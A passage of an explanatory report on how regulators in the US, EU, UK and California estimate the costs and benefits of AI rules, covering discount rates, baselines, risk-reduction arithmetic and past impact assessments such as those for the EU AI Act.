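# AI risk estimates for regulatory impact assessment and cost-benefit analysis

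## What a regulatory impact assessment asks for

Before a government adopts a proposed rule, officials write an impact assessment, which analyzes the rule's expected costs, benefits and alternatives. It usually centers on a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the rule's effects and expresses as many of them as possible in money. Governments have long written these assessments for car safety standards and air pollution limits, and they now write them for rules on artificial intelligence (AI) too.

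The benefits of an AI rule are unusually hard to estimate. A company can estimate what a testing requirement will cost it in salaries, computing time and delay. The benefit is harm that does not happen, and to estimate it an analyst needs to know how bad the harm would be, how likely it is without the rule, and how much the rule would change that likelihood. Banks and police forces keep records of some losses involving AI, such as fraud with cloned voices. Nobody has records of an AI-assisted attack that kills many thousands of people, because none has happened. Researchers, forecasters and insurers have offered estimates for both sorts of harm. Whether officials can use those estimates depends on the calculation they have to make.

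### The calculation

In words, the calculation for a single year is:

net benefit = (risk reduction × value of harm) + other benefits − costs

Analysts then discount each year's result and add the years together:

NB = Σ [ (Δp_t × H_t) + B_t − C_t ] ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here Δp_t is the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of the harm in year t. If a rule makes the harm smaller rather than less likely, the reduction in size replaces Δp_t. H_t is the value of the harm if it occurs, B_t is other benefits, and C_t is costs. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which analysts reduce future sums to compare them with present ones. Analysts measure everything against a baseline of what would happen without the rule, including changes already under way. If developers would run half of the required tests anyway, analysts count neither the benefits nor the costs of that half.

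The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2025), a manual for the Commission's own staff, calls the same sum net present value and shows how much the discount rate can affect it. In its example, three options each cost 100 in the first year. Option A's largest receipts come at the end, while most of option C's come in the early years. Option A ranks first at a discount rate of 1 percent and last at 10 percent.

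A simple invented rule shows where AI research would enter a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose an agency proposes to make developers test every new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, where frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The rule costs $500 million a year. It is meant to prevent one kind of event, which would do $200 billion of harm inside the country, counting deaths, damage and lost output.

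Suppose further that the tests cut the yearly probability of the event from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. The expected harm avoided is 0.4 percent of $200 billion, or $800 million a year, which gives the rule a net benefit of $300 million a year. Over ten years, at a 3 percent discount rate, that is worth about $2.6 billion today. If the tests cut the probability only to 0.9 percent, the expected harm avoided falls to $200 million a year, and the rule has a net loss of $300 million a year. A difference of 0.3 percentage points turns the net benefit into a net loss, and no one has measured the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster anywhere near that precisely.

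The discount rate matters much less in this example because the costs and benefits occur in the same years. At 7 percent, the ten-year gain is $2.1 billion instead of $2.6 billion. The rate becomes decisive when the cost is immediate and the harm is decades away.

### Who writes and who checks in the United States

The agency that proposes a rule writes its own assessment, and the general duty to do so comes from the president. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 allowed agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which requires only that the benefits justify the costs. Later presidents of both parties kept Clinton's order (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*), and it is still in force. Barack Obama restated its principles in a 2011 order (Federal Register,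 2011). Agencies must weigh qualitative benefits and costs along with quantitative ones, so they must still consider effects that have no price.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), does the checking. Its staff decide whether a draft rule is significant, review it, and can bring in other departments. Rules need the most analysis if they have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or a material adverse effect on such things as a sector of the economy, jobs or public health. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023) reported that Joe Biden's administration had doubled the dollar threshold to $200 million that year. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) shows that it was back at $100 million in July. The invented testing rule, at $500 million a year, would qualify under either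 threshold.

Until 2025, independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission were not subject to this review. Donald Trump's Executive Order 14215 changed that, and under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) they must submit their rules to OIRA at every stage, from advance notice to final text. Consumer protection and financial regulators may well write some of the rules on AI, and those rules would now go to OIRA too.

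Judges may be the last to review the assessment, because it becomes part of the record in any lawsuit against the rule, as Livermore explains in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022). A court can strike down a rule that it finds "arbitrary or capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so an agency that rests its case on a disputed probability of disaster should expect the regulated companies' lawyers to challenge that number.

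### Two versions of Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is OMB's guidance to federal agencies on regulatory analysis. OMB issued the first version in September 2003 and a thorough revision in November 2023 (OMB, 2023). The revision lasted little more than a year. The two versions give quite different results for a rare and very large harm.

| | 2003 text (in force) | 2023 text (revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7%, with results at both; a lower rate as an extra test where effects reach later generations | 2% by default, with lower rates for the far future |
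| Geographic scope | US citizens and residents; effects abroad in a separate account | A global point of view |
| Uncertainty | Sensitivity tests; a formal probability analysis for rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more | Similar tests, with more attention to risk aversion |
| Effects that are hard to price | Description, or break-even analysis | More freedom to leave them out of the money total |
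| Catastrophic harm | No separate method | More weight, through the lower rate, the global view and risk aversion |

The value of preventing a future event depends on the discount rate. If the $200 billion event is fifty years away, preventing it with certainty is worth $6.8 billion today at 7 percent, $46 billion at 3 percent and $74 billion at 2 percent. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB raised the default rate from 1.7 percent in the April 2023 draft to 2.0 percent in the final text.

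Geographic scope can matter as much, because a failure of a widely used AI system can harm people in more than one country. If half of the $200 billion fell on other countries, an agency following the 2003 text would put $100 billion in its main total and report the rest separately, while the cost to American developers would stay the same.

Risk aversion is the willingness to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin, which is why people buy insurance. An analyst who allows for it gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $200 billion more weight than a certain loss of $200 million, even though the expected loss is $200 million in both cases.

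Economists disagreed about whether the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 was partisan. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of OMB's eight peer reviewers, says with some caveats that research since 2003 justified an update. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi are more critical and describe the revision as a change to the guidelines in support of the Biden administration's social justice initiatives. They may have been referring to the provision for distributional weights, which let an agency count a dollar as worth more to a poor household than to a rich one.

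On January 31, 2025, Trump ordered OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and all its appendices and to reinstate the text of September 17, 2003 (Executive Order 14192, Section 6(b), Federal Register, 2025). The Center for Progressive Reform, a critic of the order, treats the 2003 text as back in force. Another order from that month, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), requires agencies to report a rule's global effects separately from its domestic ones.

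### What has changed since

The order that restored the circular also added a second test, which ignores benefits. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten old ones for repeal and offset the new costs with savings from those repeals. The testing rule's sponsor would have to find $500 million a year in savings elsewhere, even if the rule prevented harm worth many times that amount. Fraas and colleagues conclude that the order in effect replaces the benefit-cost test for new rules with one that compares only costs and cost savings.

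The order exempts regulations that concern a military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs function. A rule requiring the same tests of the same models could therefore be subject to the offset requirement if issued for consumer protection but exempt if issued for security.

It is less clear how much the requirement constrains agencies. The administration's accounts show very large savings, and in August the American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) put the cost of the year's final rules at minus $1.1 trillion. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) raises the question of whether such totals reflect real deregulation or housekeeping. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan*, by September the White House was talking less about the ten-for-one target and more about individual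 rollbacks.

Repeals now get lighter treatment than new rules. An OMB memorandum of October 2025 dropped the analysis requirement for repeals of rules that an agency considers "facially unlawful" and set a presumptive 14-day review period for those repeals. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Shapiro (2025), a former OIRA analyst, fears that the damage will outlast this president. He reasons that if one administration can skip the analysis when it deregulates, the next will have little reason to require it when it regulates.

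The event of 2026 with the most direct bearing on AI was a rule on nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in January without a dollar figure for the health benefits. The agency had given such figures for about thirty years. It cited uncertainty in how people respond to a given concentration of pollutant, in its air quality models, and in the value of preventing an early death. It described the health effects in words but reported the costs and savings to businesses in dollars. Fraas and colleagues object that this makes the health effects less prominent in any decision. In November, Farber (2026) argued more broadly in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

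Estimates of catastrophic AI risk have nothing comparable to the decades of epidemiology on air pollution. If uncertainty like the EPA's is enough to leave a benefit out of the monetary total, an agency could leave out almost every benefit of the testing rule, and the published total would show a loss of $500 million a year.

The main structure has survived all this. Agencies must still give OIRA a cost-benefit analysis of their major rules, and people still disagree about how widely that requirement should apply. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argued that tax and benefit rules should be exempt because the analysis provides little useful guidance on them. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) excerpted their article in November.

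### The European Union

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, assesses its own proposals under its *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021). Its working methods, which the Regulatory Scrutiny Board quotes, call for an impact assessment of every initiative likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, and for a positive opinion from the Board. The Board is the Commission's own quality controller and is independent of the departments that write the drafts. The *RSB Report 2023* says the Board judges the evidence and logic of a proposal and leaves the political objectives to the commissioners. For an AI testing law, the Board could therefore object to weak risk figures but not to the choice of which risk to address.

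Unlike the US process, the EU process covers bills as well as detailed rules, since the Commission proposes both, and its analysts may do without a single monetary total. The Commission's toolbox includes both cost-benefit analysis and multi-criteria analysis, which keeps each effect in its own unit, such as euros for compliance costs, a probability distribution for an added risk of leukemia, or a verbal grade for social exclusion. The Commission describes most of its assessments as a blend of the two. Where analysts discount, the central rate is 3 percent after inflation, and the Commission recommends repeating the calculation at rates at least one percentage point higher and lower. It also prefers a range of results to a single value, since one number can give a "spurious impression of accuracy".

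That advice suits AI risk well, up to a point. In the toolbox's fuller method for handling uncertainty, an analyst first assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, then runs the model many times. The difficult step is choosing a distribution for the annual probability of an unprecedented AI disaster.

The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (April 28, 2026) sets out changes to the system. Staff will begin each assessment with a "matrix of key impacts" and concentrate on those effects. The Board will see more files, but on smaller initiatives it will give only recommendations, without a positive or negative verdict. Urgent proposals will have a faster track. In the most extreme cases, the Commission may adopt a proposal and publish the analysis, including costs and benefits, up to three months later.

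A bill drafted in the weeks after a serious AI incident could plausibly take the urgent track, since the grounds for urgency include shocks, crises and "political context". The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, objected to this on the day of publication in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026). It noted that the European Ombudsman had already found maladministration in earlier uses of urgency. The Ombudswoman, Anjinho, presented those findings to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in September, in *Ombudsman findings regarding urgent decision making and better regulation* (2026). The Commission answers its critics that it will carry out more assessments than before and keep exceptions strictly limited. The Good Lobby replies in *The Commission’s response to our demand* (2026) that recording a shortcut does not prevent it. That seems right,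 though a published record does at least give the Ombudsman evidence to examine.

The new approach already applies, but the detailed rules have not yet been updated to match. In late August 2026 the European Commission's *Better regulation* page still listed the guidelines of November 2021 and the toolbox of December 2025. In *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society*, the EEB expected them to be revised over the coming months.

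### The United Kingdom

British departments write their own assessments too, and the Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of outside experts, has traditionally given opinions on the larger ones. The method comes from the Treasury's Green Book, whose discounting rules are unusually explicit about catastrophe. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) divides the standard rate of 3.5 percent into three parts: 0.5 percentage points for impatience, 2 points because people in future will probably be richer and value an extra pound less, and 1 point for "catastrophic risk". This last part allows for unpredictable events, such as natural disasters, that appraisals normally leave out.

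The 1-point allowance is not a forecast of an AI disaster. A rule meant to make catastrophe less likely should lower the allowance a little, which would raise the present value of every other long-lived public project. But the allowance is constant, so an assessment of the rule doesn't count this benefit.

For effects on health and life, the discount rate is 1.5 percent, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. Both this rate and the standard rate fall after thirty years. At the Treasury's rates, $200 billion of harm fifty years from now has a present value of about $39 billion if it is all damage to property and output, and $99 billion if it is all loss of life. A British analyst would therefore have to separate the hypothetical event's deaths from its other damage before discounting. For horizons beyond fifty years, the Treasury also asks for a second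 calculation without the impatience component, so that ministers can see how much of the result comes from preferring the present to the future.

### Policies that need no assessment

Much AI policy is made outside these procedures. Executive Order 12866 binds federal agencies, but not Congress or state legislatures. If Congress wrote the testing requirement directly into a statute, no one would have to show that its benefits justified its costs, though any regulation an agency wrote to fill in the details would be subject to review. In the EU, the Commission assesses its original proposal, but the Parliament and the Council of member governments can then amend it heavily. According to the Commission, the Council has never assessed the impact of its own amendments, and the Parliament has stopped doing so, so the final law can contain obligations whose costs no one has estimated.

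Voluntary commitments need no assessment either. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Like the invented rule, those measures cost money and aim to reduce risk. If an agency had imposed them by regulation at a similar cost, it would have had to give OIRA an estimate of the cost and the risk reduction.

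A government that leaves a danger alone also never has to publish the expected harm, because OIRA reviews what agencies send it and has little say over what they choose to work on. Livermore thinks this matters more for catastrophes than any flaw in the cost-benefit formula. He grants that discounting gives less weight to disasters far in the future, and that adding up the value of the lives lost in an extinction leaves out everyone who would have lived later. He proposes a standing Catastrophic Risk Review, in which OIRA would look for dangers that agencies are neglecting, including advanced AI, and for affordable ways to reduce them. As a precedent, he cites the "prompt letters" that OIRA sent agencies under George W. Bush about worthwhile actions they were not taking.

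## What past assessments of AI rules measured and left out

Officials in Brussels, London and Sacramento have assessed rules on AI. In the European and British assessments, officials estimated the cost of complying but described most of the harm they hoped to prevent only in words. The cost estimates were rough, and critics soon disputed the European one.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission published its assessment of the AI Act alongside the draft law in April 2021. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had given it a positive opinion at the second attempt. Officials compared five options with a baseline of no new EU law:

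- Option 1 was a voluntary label for trustworthy AI.
- Option 2 was a series of separate laws, each for one troublesome use.
- Option 3 set binding requirements for high-risk uses only, such as software that screens job applicants.
- Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for other uses. The Commission chose this one.
- Option 4 applied the binding requirements to every AI system.

| Option | Compliance costs by 2025 | Cost of proving compliance | Protection of safety and rights, against the baseline |
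|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary | €0 | No more effective |
| 2 | Not estimated | Not estimated | Partially more effective |
| 3 | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million | More effective |
| 3+ | As option 3, plus voluntary costs | Slightly above €100 million | More effective |
| 4 | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion | Much more effective |

The Commission expected the Act to reduce deaths, injuries, damage to property and unintended discrimination. It also expected people to trust AI more and therefore to buy more of it. It did not estimate the monetary value of any of these benefits when it compared the options. The largest benefit figure is in a footnote, which cites an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. That is a forecast of economic growth,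 and the Commission did not compare it with the costs.

The Commission had no monetary value for the extra protection, so it had to choose by judgment. Option 4 would have protected people best, but its compliance cost was at least €2.5 billion higher than option 3's. The Commission rejected it as not cost-effective because many of the additional systems it would have covered carried little or no risk. That is a sensible argument for limiting which systems the rules cover, but it doesn't show whether the Commission chose the right limit.

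The 2021 draft had no special obligations for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The Parliament and the Council added them during negotiations, along with further duties for models that pose "systemic risk". These provisions are the most relevant to catastrophic harm, and they became law without their own impact assessment.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify parts of the Act and to delay its high-risk requirements. It published a staff working document with the proposal instead of a full impact assessment. Officials can estimate the savings from a delay by shifting the old compliance cost estimates to later years. The loss from a delay is whatever harm the requirements would have prevented in the meantime, and the 2021 assessment has no figure for that.

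### The dispute over the Act's costs

The cost figures came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Devenyi, Georgiev, de Pierrefeu and other contractors, who used the Standard Cost Model. In this model, an analyst lists the tasks a law creates, estimates the hours each takes, and multiplies the hours by a standard wage.

The contractors assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for information to users, €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, and €7,764 for human oversight. The total is €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost. DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, put that percentage in its headline about the study.

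The Commission's own figure was 4 to 5 percent. The Commission left out the cost of robustness and accuracy, because a company has to make sure its product works even without the law, and the cost of human oversight, because that falls mostly on the buyer of the system. It then cut the remaining €10,780 by about a third, to allow for other steps that developers would take anyway, to get €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

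The US technology think tank ITIF warned in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) of significant costs to European businesses and consumers from what it called the world's most restrictive regulation of AI. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the same organization, published its own cost report. Haataja and Bryson (2021) replied in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Center had apparently missed the basic point that the Commission excluded some of the contractors' cost categories, so readers have to treat the contractors' study and the Commission's assessment as separate sources.

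Neither percentage is quite right for a cost-benefit analysis. The Commission correctly excluded work that companies would do anyway, since that belongs in the baseline. But human oversight is a yearly cost of the law, whoever pays for it. Adding it back brings the first-year cost to about €14,000 or €15,000 per system, which is 8 or 9 percent.

The Commission's upper forecast for AI investment in the EU in 2025 was €65 billion. If the law covered every system, compliance would cost about €11 billion at 17 percent of investment, and about €3 billion at 4 to 5 percent. The Commission then assumed that only 5 to 15 percent of systems would count as high-risk, which gave its estimate of €100 million to €500 million.

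The Commission presumed that companies facing an outside audit would already have a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it designs and tests its products. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected to this treatment and calculated that setting up such a system would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized European company by 40 percent. For the company in the calculation, which has a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 percent, the implied cost is about €400,000.

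Voss is persuasive about new companies, which would have to build the system from nothing. But Voss's example assumes a company with €1 million in profit, and by the Commission's figures the average small or medium-sized company adds only €174,000 a year in value. A company of that size could not pay €400,000, so it would need a much simpler system or have to stay out of high-risk AI.

### The UK's −£167.6 million

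The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (March 2023) compared three ways of regulating AI with doing nothing. Under option 1, existing regulators would apply advisory principles, such as fairness and transparency. Option 2 would add a legal duty to take account of the principles and a central team to coordinate the regulators. Option 3 would create a new AI regulator with binding requirements modeled on the EU's draft AI Act.

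| | Priced costs | Priced benefits | Net present value | Reduction in AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | £203.4 million | £35.9 million | −£167.6 million | Low |
| Option 2 | £387.0 million | £35.9 million | −£351.1 million | Medium |
| Option 3 | £7,566.7 million | £56.7 million | −£7,510.1 million | High |

The totals cover ten years at the Treasury's 3.5 percent discount rate. For option 1, the costs have four parts:

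- Regulators' staff come to £45.0 million. Officials assumed that 61 regulators, with 300 employees each, would expand by 0.2 percent. That is about 37 people in all.
- The time companies spend reading the new guidance comes to £2.7 million.
- Compliance comes to £107.4 million. Officials took the cost per system under the EU's draft Act and assumed that companies would spend a tenth of it under voluntary principles. They also assumed that half of AI companies would act, and one in twenty of the companies that only use AI.
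- Lost profit comes to £48.4 million. Officials expected closer scrutiny under existing law to drive about 11 AI companies out of business.

Officials put a monetary value on only one benefit, extra profit for AI companies. They assumed that option 1 would raise public trust in AI by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They took the link between perceived risk and willingness to buy from a study of online shopping, and rated their confidence in it as weak. They applied it to AI revenues of £11.2 billion and a 10 percent profit margin, and estimated a gain of £2.7 million in 2023. Better data sharing added £0.1 million, and the ten-year total was £35.9 million.

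The −£167.6 million is therefore what option 1 would cost regulators and companies, less some additional sales of AI, and includes no benefit from preventing harm. Elsewhere in the document, officials describe biased hiring software, political deepfakes, recommendation algorithms that encourage addiction, and pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. They also discuss existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can solve problems in any field that requires human-level intelligence. Someone might program such a system to do something devastating, or it might pursue a harmless goal in a destructive way. They concluded that it was "prudent and sensible" to prepare, but gave neither a probability nor a value for this risk.

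Officials priced one harm as an illustration. An economic consultancy had estimated in 2018 that workplace discrimination cost the UK £127 billion. If AI caused 1 percent of that, and regulation made a discriminatory outcome 10 percent less likely, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. Officials left this sum out of the total. They could not tell what period the £127 billion covered, because the consultancy's report was no longer online.

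Whether the policy has a net benefit or a net loss depends on how long the gain lasts. If the £100 million is a single gain, option 1 still has a net loss of about £68 million. If it recurs every year for ten years, it is worth about £830 million at the Treasury's discount rate, and options 1 and 2 both have large net benefits. Neither the 1 percent nor the 10 percent is based on evidence, so this does not prove that the policy was worth having, but it does show that the negative estimate is weak evidence that it wasn't.

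The department preferred option 2, even though by its own totals that option had a net loss more than twice as large as option 1's, because it judged that option 2 best balanced reducing risk against the burden on business. Officials reached that view by listing pros and cons under each policy objective and grading the options red, amber or green. They planned to launch the framework without the legal duty at first, and to drop the duty altogether if it proved unnecessary.

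Officials tested how much the totals changed under different assumptions about the number of companies affected, the number of AI systems per company, the share of systems that would count as high-risk, and the increase in demand. The high-risk share made the largest difference. The central estimate was 8 percent, but in a 2022 survey 33 percent of respondents thought they could fall into that class. At 33 percent, the compliance cost of option 3 rises from £6.7 billion to £21 billion. The same share would raise the European Commission's compliance estimate to about €1 billion, double the top of its range. None of the four tests varied the amount of harm prevented, because officials had not estimated it.

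### California

California has regulated automated decisions through privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) proposed a package that would update existing privacy regulations, clarify when insurers must follow them, and require some businesses to carry out cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. It would also implement consumers' rights to get information about automated decision-making and to opt out of it. Economists from a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento, assessed the package for the agency (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*).

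The total cost of such a package includes more than the cost of regulating AI, because a company would need the cybersecurity audit whether or not it used AI. The benefits of the audits are also the easiest to price, because companies, insurers and police already keep records of losses from the data breaches and online theft that the audits are meant to prevent. An unfair automated decision about a loan or a job may leave no record, since the applicant often does not know that software was involved.

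In its statement of reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency described the harm to consumers in words. It argued that businesses process personal information on a large scale and out of consumers' view, that consumers have little control over it, and that cognitive biases lead them to misjudge the risk. The last point complicates putting a dollar value on privacy, because economists often value a harm by what people will pay to avoid it, and people who misjudge a risk will pay too much or too little.

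In February 2025, the state's main business lobby attacked both the draft rules and the assessment. CalChamber (2025) argued that the agency had exceeded its legal powers, intruded on the legislature's and governor's ongoing work on automated decisions, and contradicted existing rights and exemptions. These objections concern the scope of the rules more than the cost estimates. If the agency had no authority to regulate a particular use of software, companies should not have to pay to comply with that part of the rules, however accurate the estimate of its cost.

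In July 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) reported that it had deleted the definition of "artificial intelligence" from the rules as no longer necessary, along with those of "deepfake" and "behavioral advertising". It had also modified the definitions of automated decision-making technology and of the "significant decisions" that the rules cover. Changes like these alter how many companies must comply, so the August 2024 assessment describes different rules from those that businesses now face. The new obligations began to apply on January 1, 2026, according to FPF (2025), a privacy think tank.

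### US federal rules

The US Commerce Department has written two rules aimed at the most advanced AI. In September 2024 it proposed that developers of the largest models report regularly on their training plans, security and safety tests. In January 2025 it issued a rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting proposal that month, and in May the department announced it would rescind the chip rule, days before companies had to comply. Neither rule therefore provides much evidence of actual compliance costs.

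The formula in the previous section would be difficult to apply to either rule. The cost of a reporting rule is mostly staff time, which an analyst can count, but the benefit depends on what officials learn from the reports, what they then do, and whether that works. The cost of restricting chip exports is mainly lost sales, which manufacturers can estimate from their order books. The benefit is that a rival state gets less capable AI, or gets it later. To put a value on that, an analyst would need to estimate the probability of a conflict and how much the chips would matter in one.

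### Why the costs get numbers

The European and British assessments generally put a monetary value on costs but not on harm. But British officials also described several costs only in words, including higher consumer prices and the loss of harmless systems that a ban might catch by accident, and they put a monetary value on a benefit, the extra sales. Voss points out that when the Commission assessed the EU's general data protection law, it calculated only what businesses would save from having one set of rules, not what compliance would cost them. In general, officials put a monetary value on what they could calculate from the number of companies, hours, wages and revenues, and those figures mostly describe costs.

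One explanation is that the evidence on harm does not exist. The British department noted in 2023 that no country's AI rules were mature enough to have been evaluated, so officials had no measured effect to use in their own estimates. AI systems also varied too much and changed too quickly for officials to extrapolate reliably from trials or surveys. Many of the harms, such as bias, had no accepted monetary value in the research literature. Even with a perfect estimate of the damage from a harmful system, officials would not have known how much their rule would reduce the risk, because nobody had observed the effect of a similar rule.

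The other explanation is that officials work with methods built for costs. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that supported the British assessment, observed in the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* that most analyses of regulation concentrate on the cost of compliance. It gave the example of the study for the AI Act, in which the contractors calculated only those costs. Analysts can use the Standard Cost Model to price an obligation before any company has had to meet it, but they have no equally routine procedure for a harm that no one has yet suffered. The first page of a British assessment also has a box for the annual net cost to business but none for harm prevented.

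The British assessment allows a rough test of the two explanations, because officials listed their assumptions and rated their confidence in each. They wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside four of the assumptions behind the compliance costs, including those about the share of companies that would act and the share of the EU's costs that they would bear. Officials used those guesses anyway, partly to show how the calculation would work, and asked the public for better ones. The two guesses in the discrimination example were no weaker, yet officials left the result out of the total. Missing evidence therefore cannot be the whole explanation for ordinary harms, since officials were willing to guess when they had a standard method for using the guess.

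For catastrophic harm, the lack of evidence is a much better explanation. The discrimination example started from a published estimate of the national loss, and guesses were used only to divide it up. Officials had no comparable starting point for a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence. They would have had to guess the probability, the damage and the effect of the rule, then multiply the three.

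## Baselines, counterfactuals and the size of the risk reduction

To estimate the benefit of an AI rule, an assessment needs the difference between the probability of a catastrophe with the rule and the probability without it. Economists call the world without the rule the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it once the rule is in force. Researchers have published many probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but putting one straight into the cost-benefit formula would overstate the rule's benefit. For the invented testing rule, multiplying the 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster by its $200 billion of harm gives $2 billion a year, four times the rule's $500 million cost. That $2 billion is the value of making the disaster impossible, which no testing rule could do.

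### Breaking the risk reduction into parts

An analyst can estimate the risk reduction by multiplying three numbers:

Δp = p₀ × s × e

Here p₀ is the baseline probability of the harm, s is the share of that risk the rule reaches (its coverage), and e is the share of the covered risk it removes (its effectiveness). Suppose the models that must undergo testing account for 80 percent of the risk, and the rest comes from foreign developers and models already in circulation. If testing removes 10 percent of the risk it reaches, the reduction is 1 percent × 80 percent × 10 percent, or 0.08 percentage points. This reduction is worth $160 million a year, so the rule has a net loss of $340 million.

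| Effectiveness | Yearly benefit at 80% coverage | Yearly benefit at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $160 million | $80 million |
| 30% | $480 million | $240 million |
| 50% | $800 million | $400 million |

At 30 percent effectiveness and 80 percent coverage, the rule's benefits are still $20 million less than its cost. In the earlier, more optimistic version of the example, tests cut the yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, which implies that testing removes half of the risk it covers.

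Coverage is the share of the risk that a rule reaches, which can differ greatly from the share of models or companies it applies to. A rule could apply to nineteen of twenty frontier models and still reach only half the risk if attackers prefer the one it leaves out.

A testing rule reduces risk only if four steps succeed. The test must reveal the dangerous capability, the developer must fix the model or withhold it, the fix must withstand people who try to get around it, and those people must not switch to another model. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success, the rule removes only 24 percent of the risk it covers.

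Errors in the baseline and the effectiveness also multiply. If each could be three times too high or too low, the $160 million benefit could be anything from about $18 million to $1.4 billion.

### What belongs in the baseline

A baseline is a forecast, since the world would change even without the rule. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 Circular A-4 with the draft of its short-lived replacement and found that under both, a baseline should account for much the same things: changes in the market, in outside conditions and in other regulations, and how far companies obey existing rules.

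Agencies have often set baselines badly even for ordinary rules. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, graded the baselines in 72 US rules from 2008 to 2010 and gave them an average of 2.4 out of 5. Four rules had an unclear baseline or none, and another fifteen had a baseline but no evidence for it.

For AI, the hardest part may be forecasting what developers will do voluntarily. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* describes how companies and civil society groups can partly fill gaps in government action, for example by managing technical risks during development or using market pressure to reward safety. An agency proposing the testing rule now would have to estimate how much of the required testing would happen anyway under the White House accord of 2026.

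If developers would do half of the required testing without the rule, the rule's costs and benefits both fall, but perhaps not equally. Developers may already run the most useful tests, so that the rule adds only the less useful ones. Or careful developers may already run every test, so that the rule mainly affects careless developers, where it could do the most good. The forecast of testing without the rule also has to cover ten years, during which companies could drop their promises. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

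An analyst can't simply copy a baseline from an expert survey. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts answered questions anonymously, saw one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The study's "business as usual" scenario assumed that companies and governments would continue their existing practices without adding any AI-specific safeguards. A regulatory baseline has to include the safeguards that companies and governments would add without the rule, so its probability of harm would probably be lower.

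Other governments' rules also affect how much a regulation reduces risk. If the EU already makes American developers test a model before selling it there, a US rule requiring the same test adds little. If other governments have no such rule, the US rule covers only part of the risk because, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes, the world might still be at risk from dangerous AI developed in countries that do not regulate it.

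The baseline can also change faster than an agency can write a rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert estimated a 0.3 percent yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. An analyst who kept using 0.3 percent would have had a baseline one-fifth of what the experts' answers implied.

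### When a capability becomes cheap to copy

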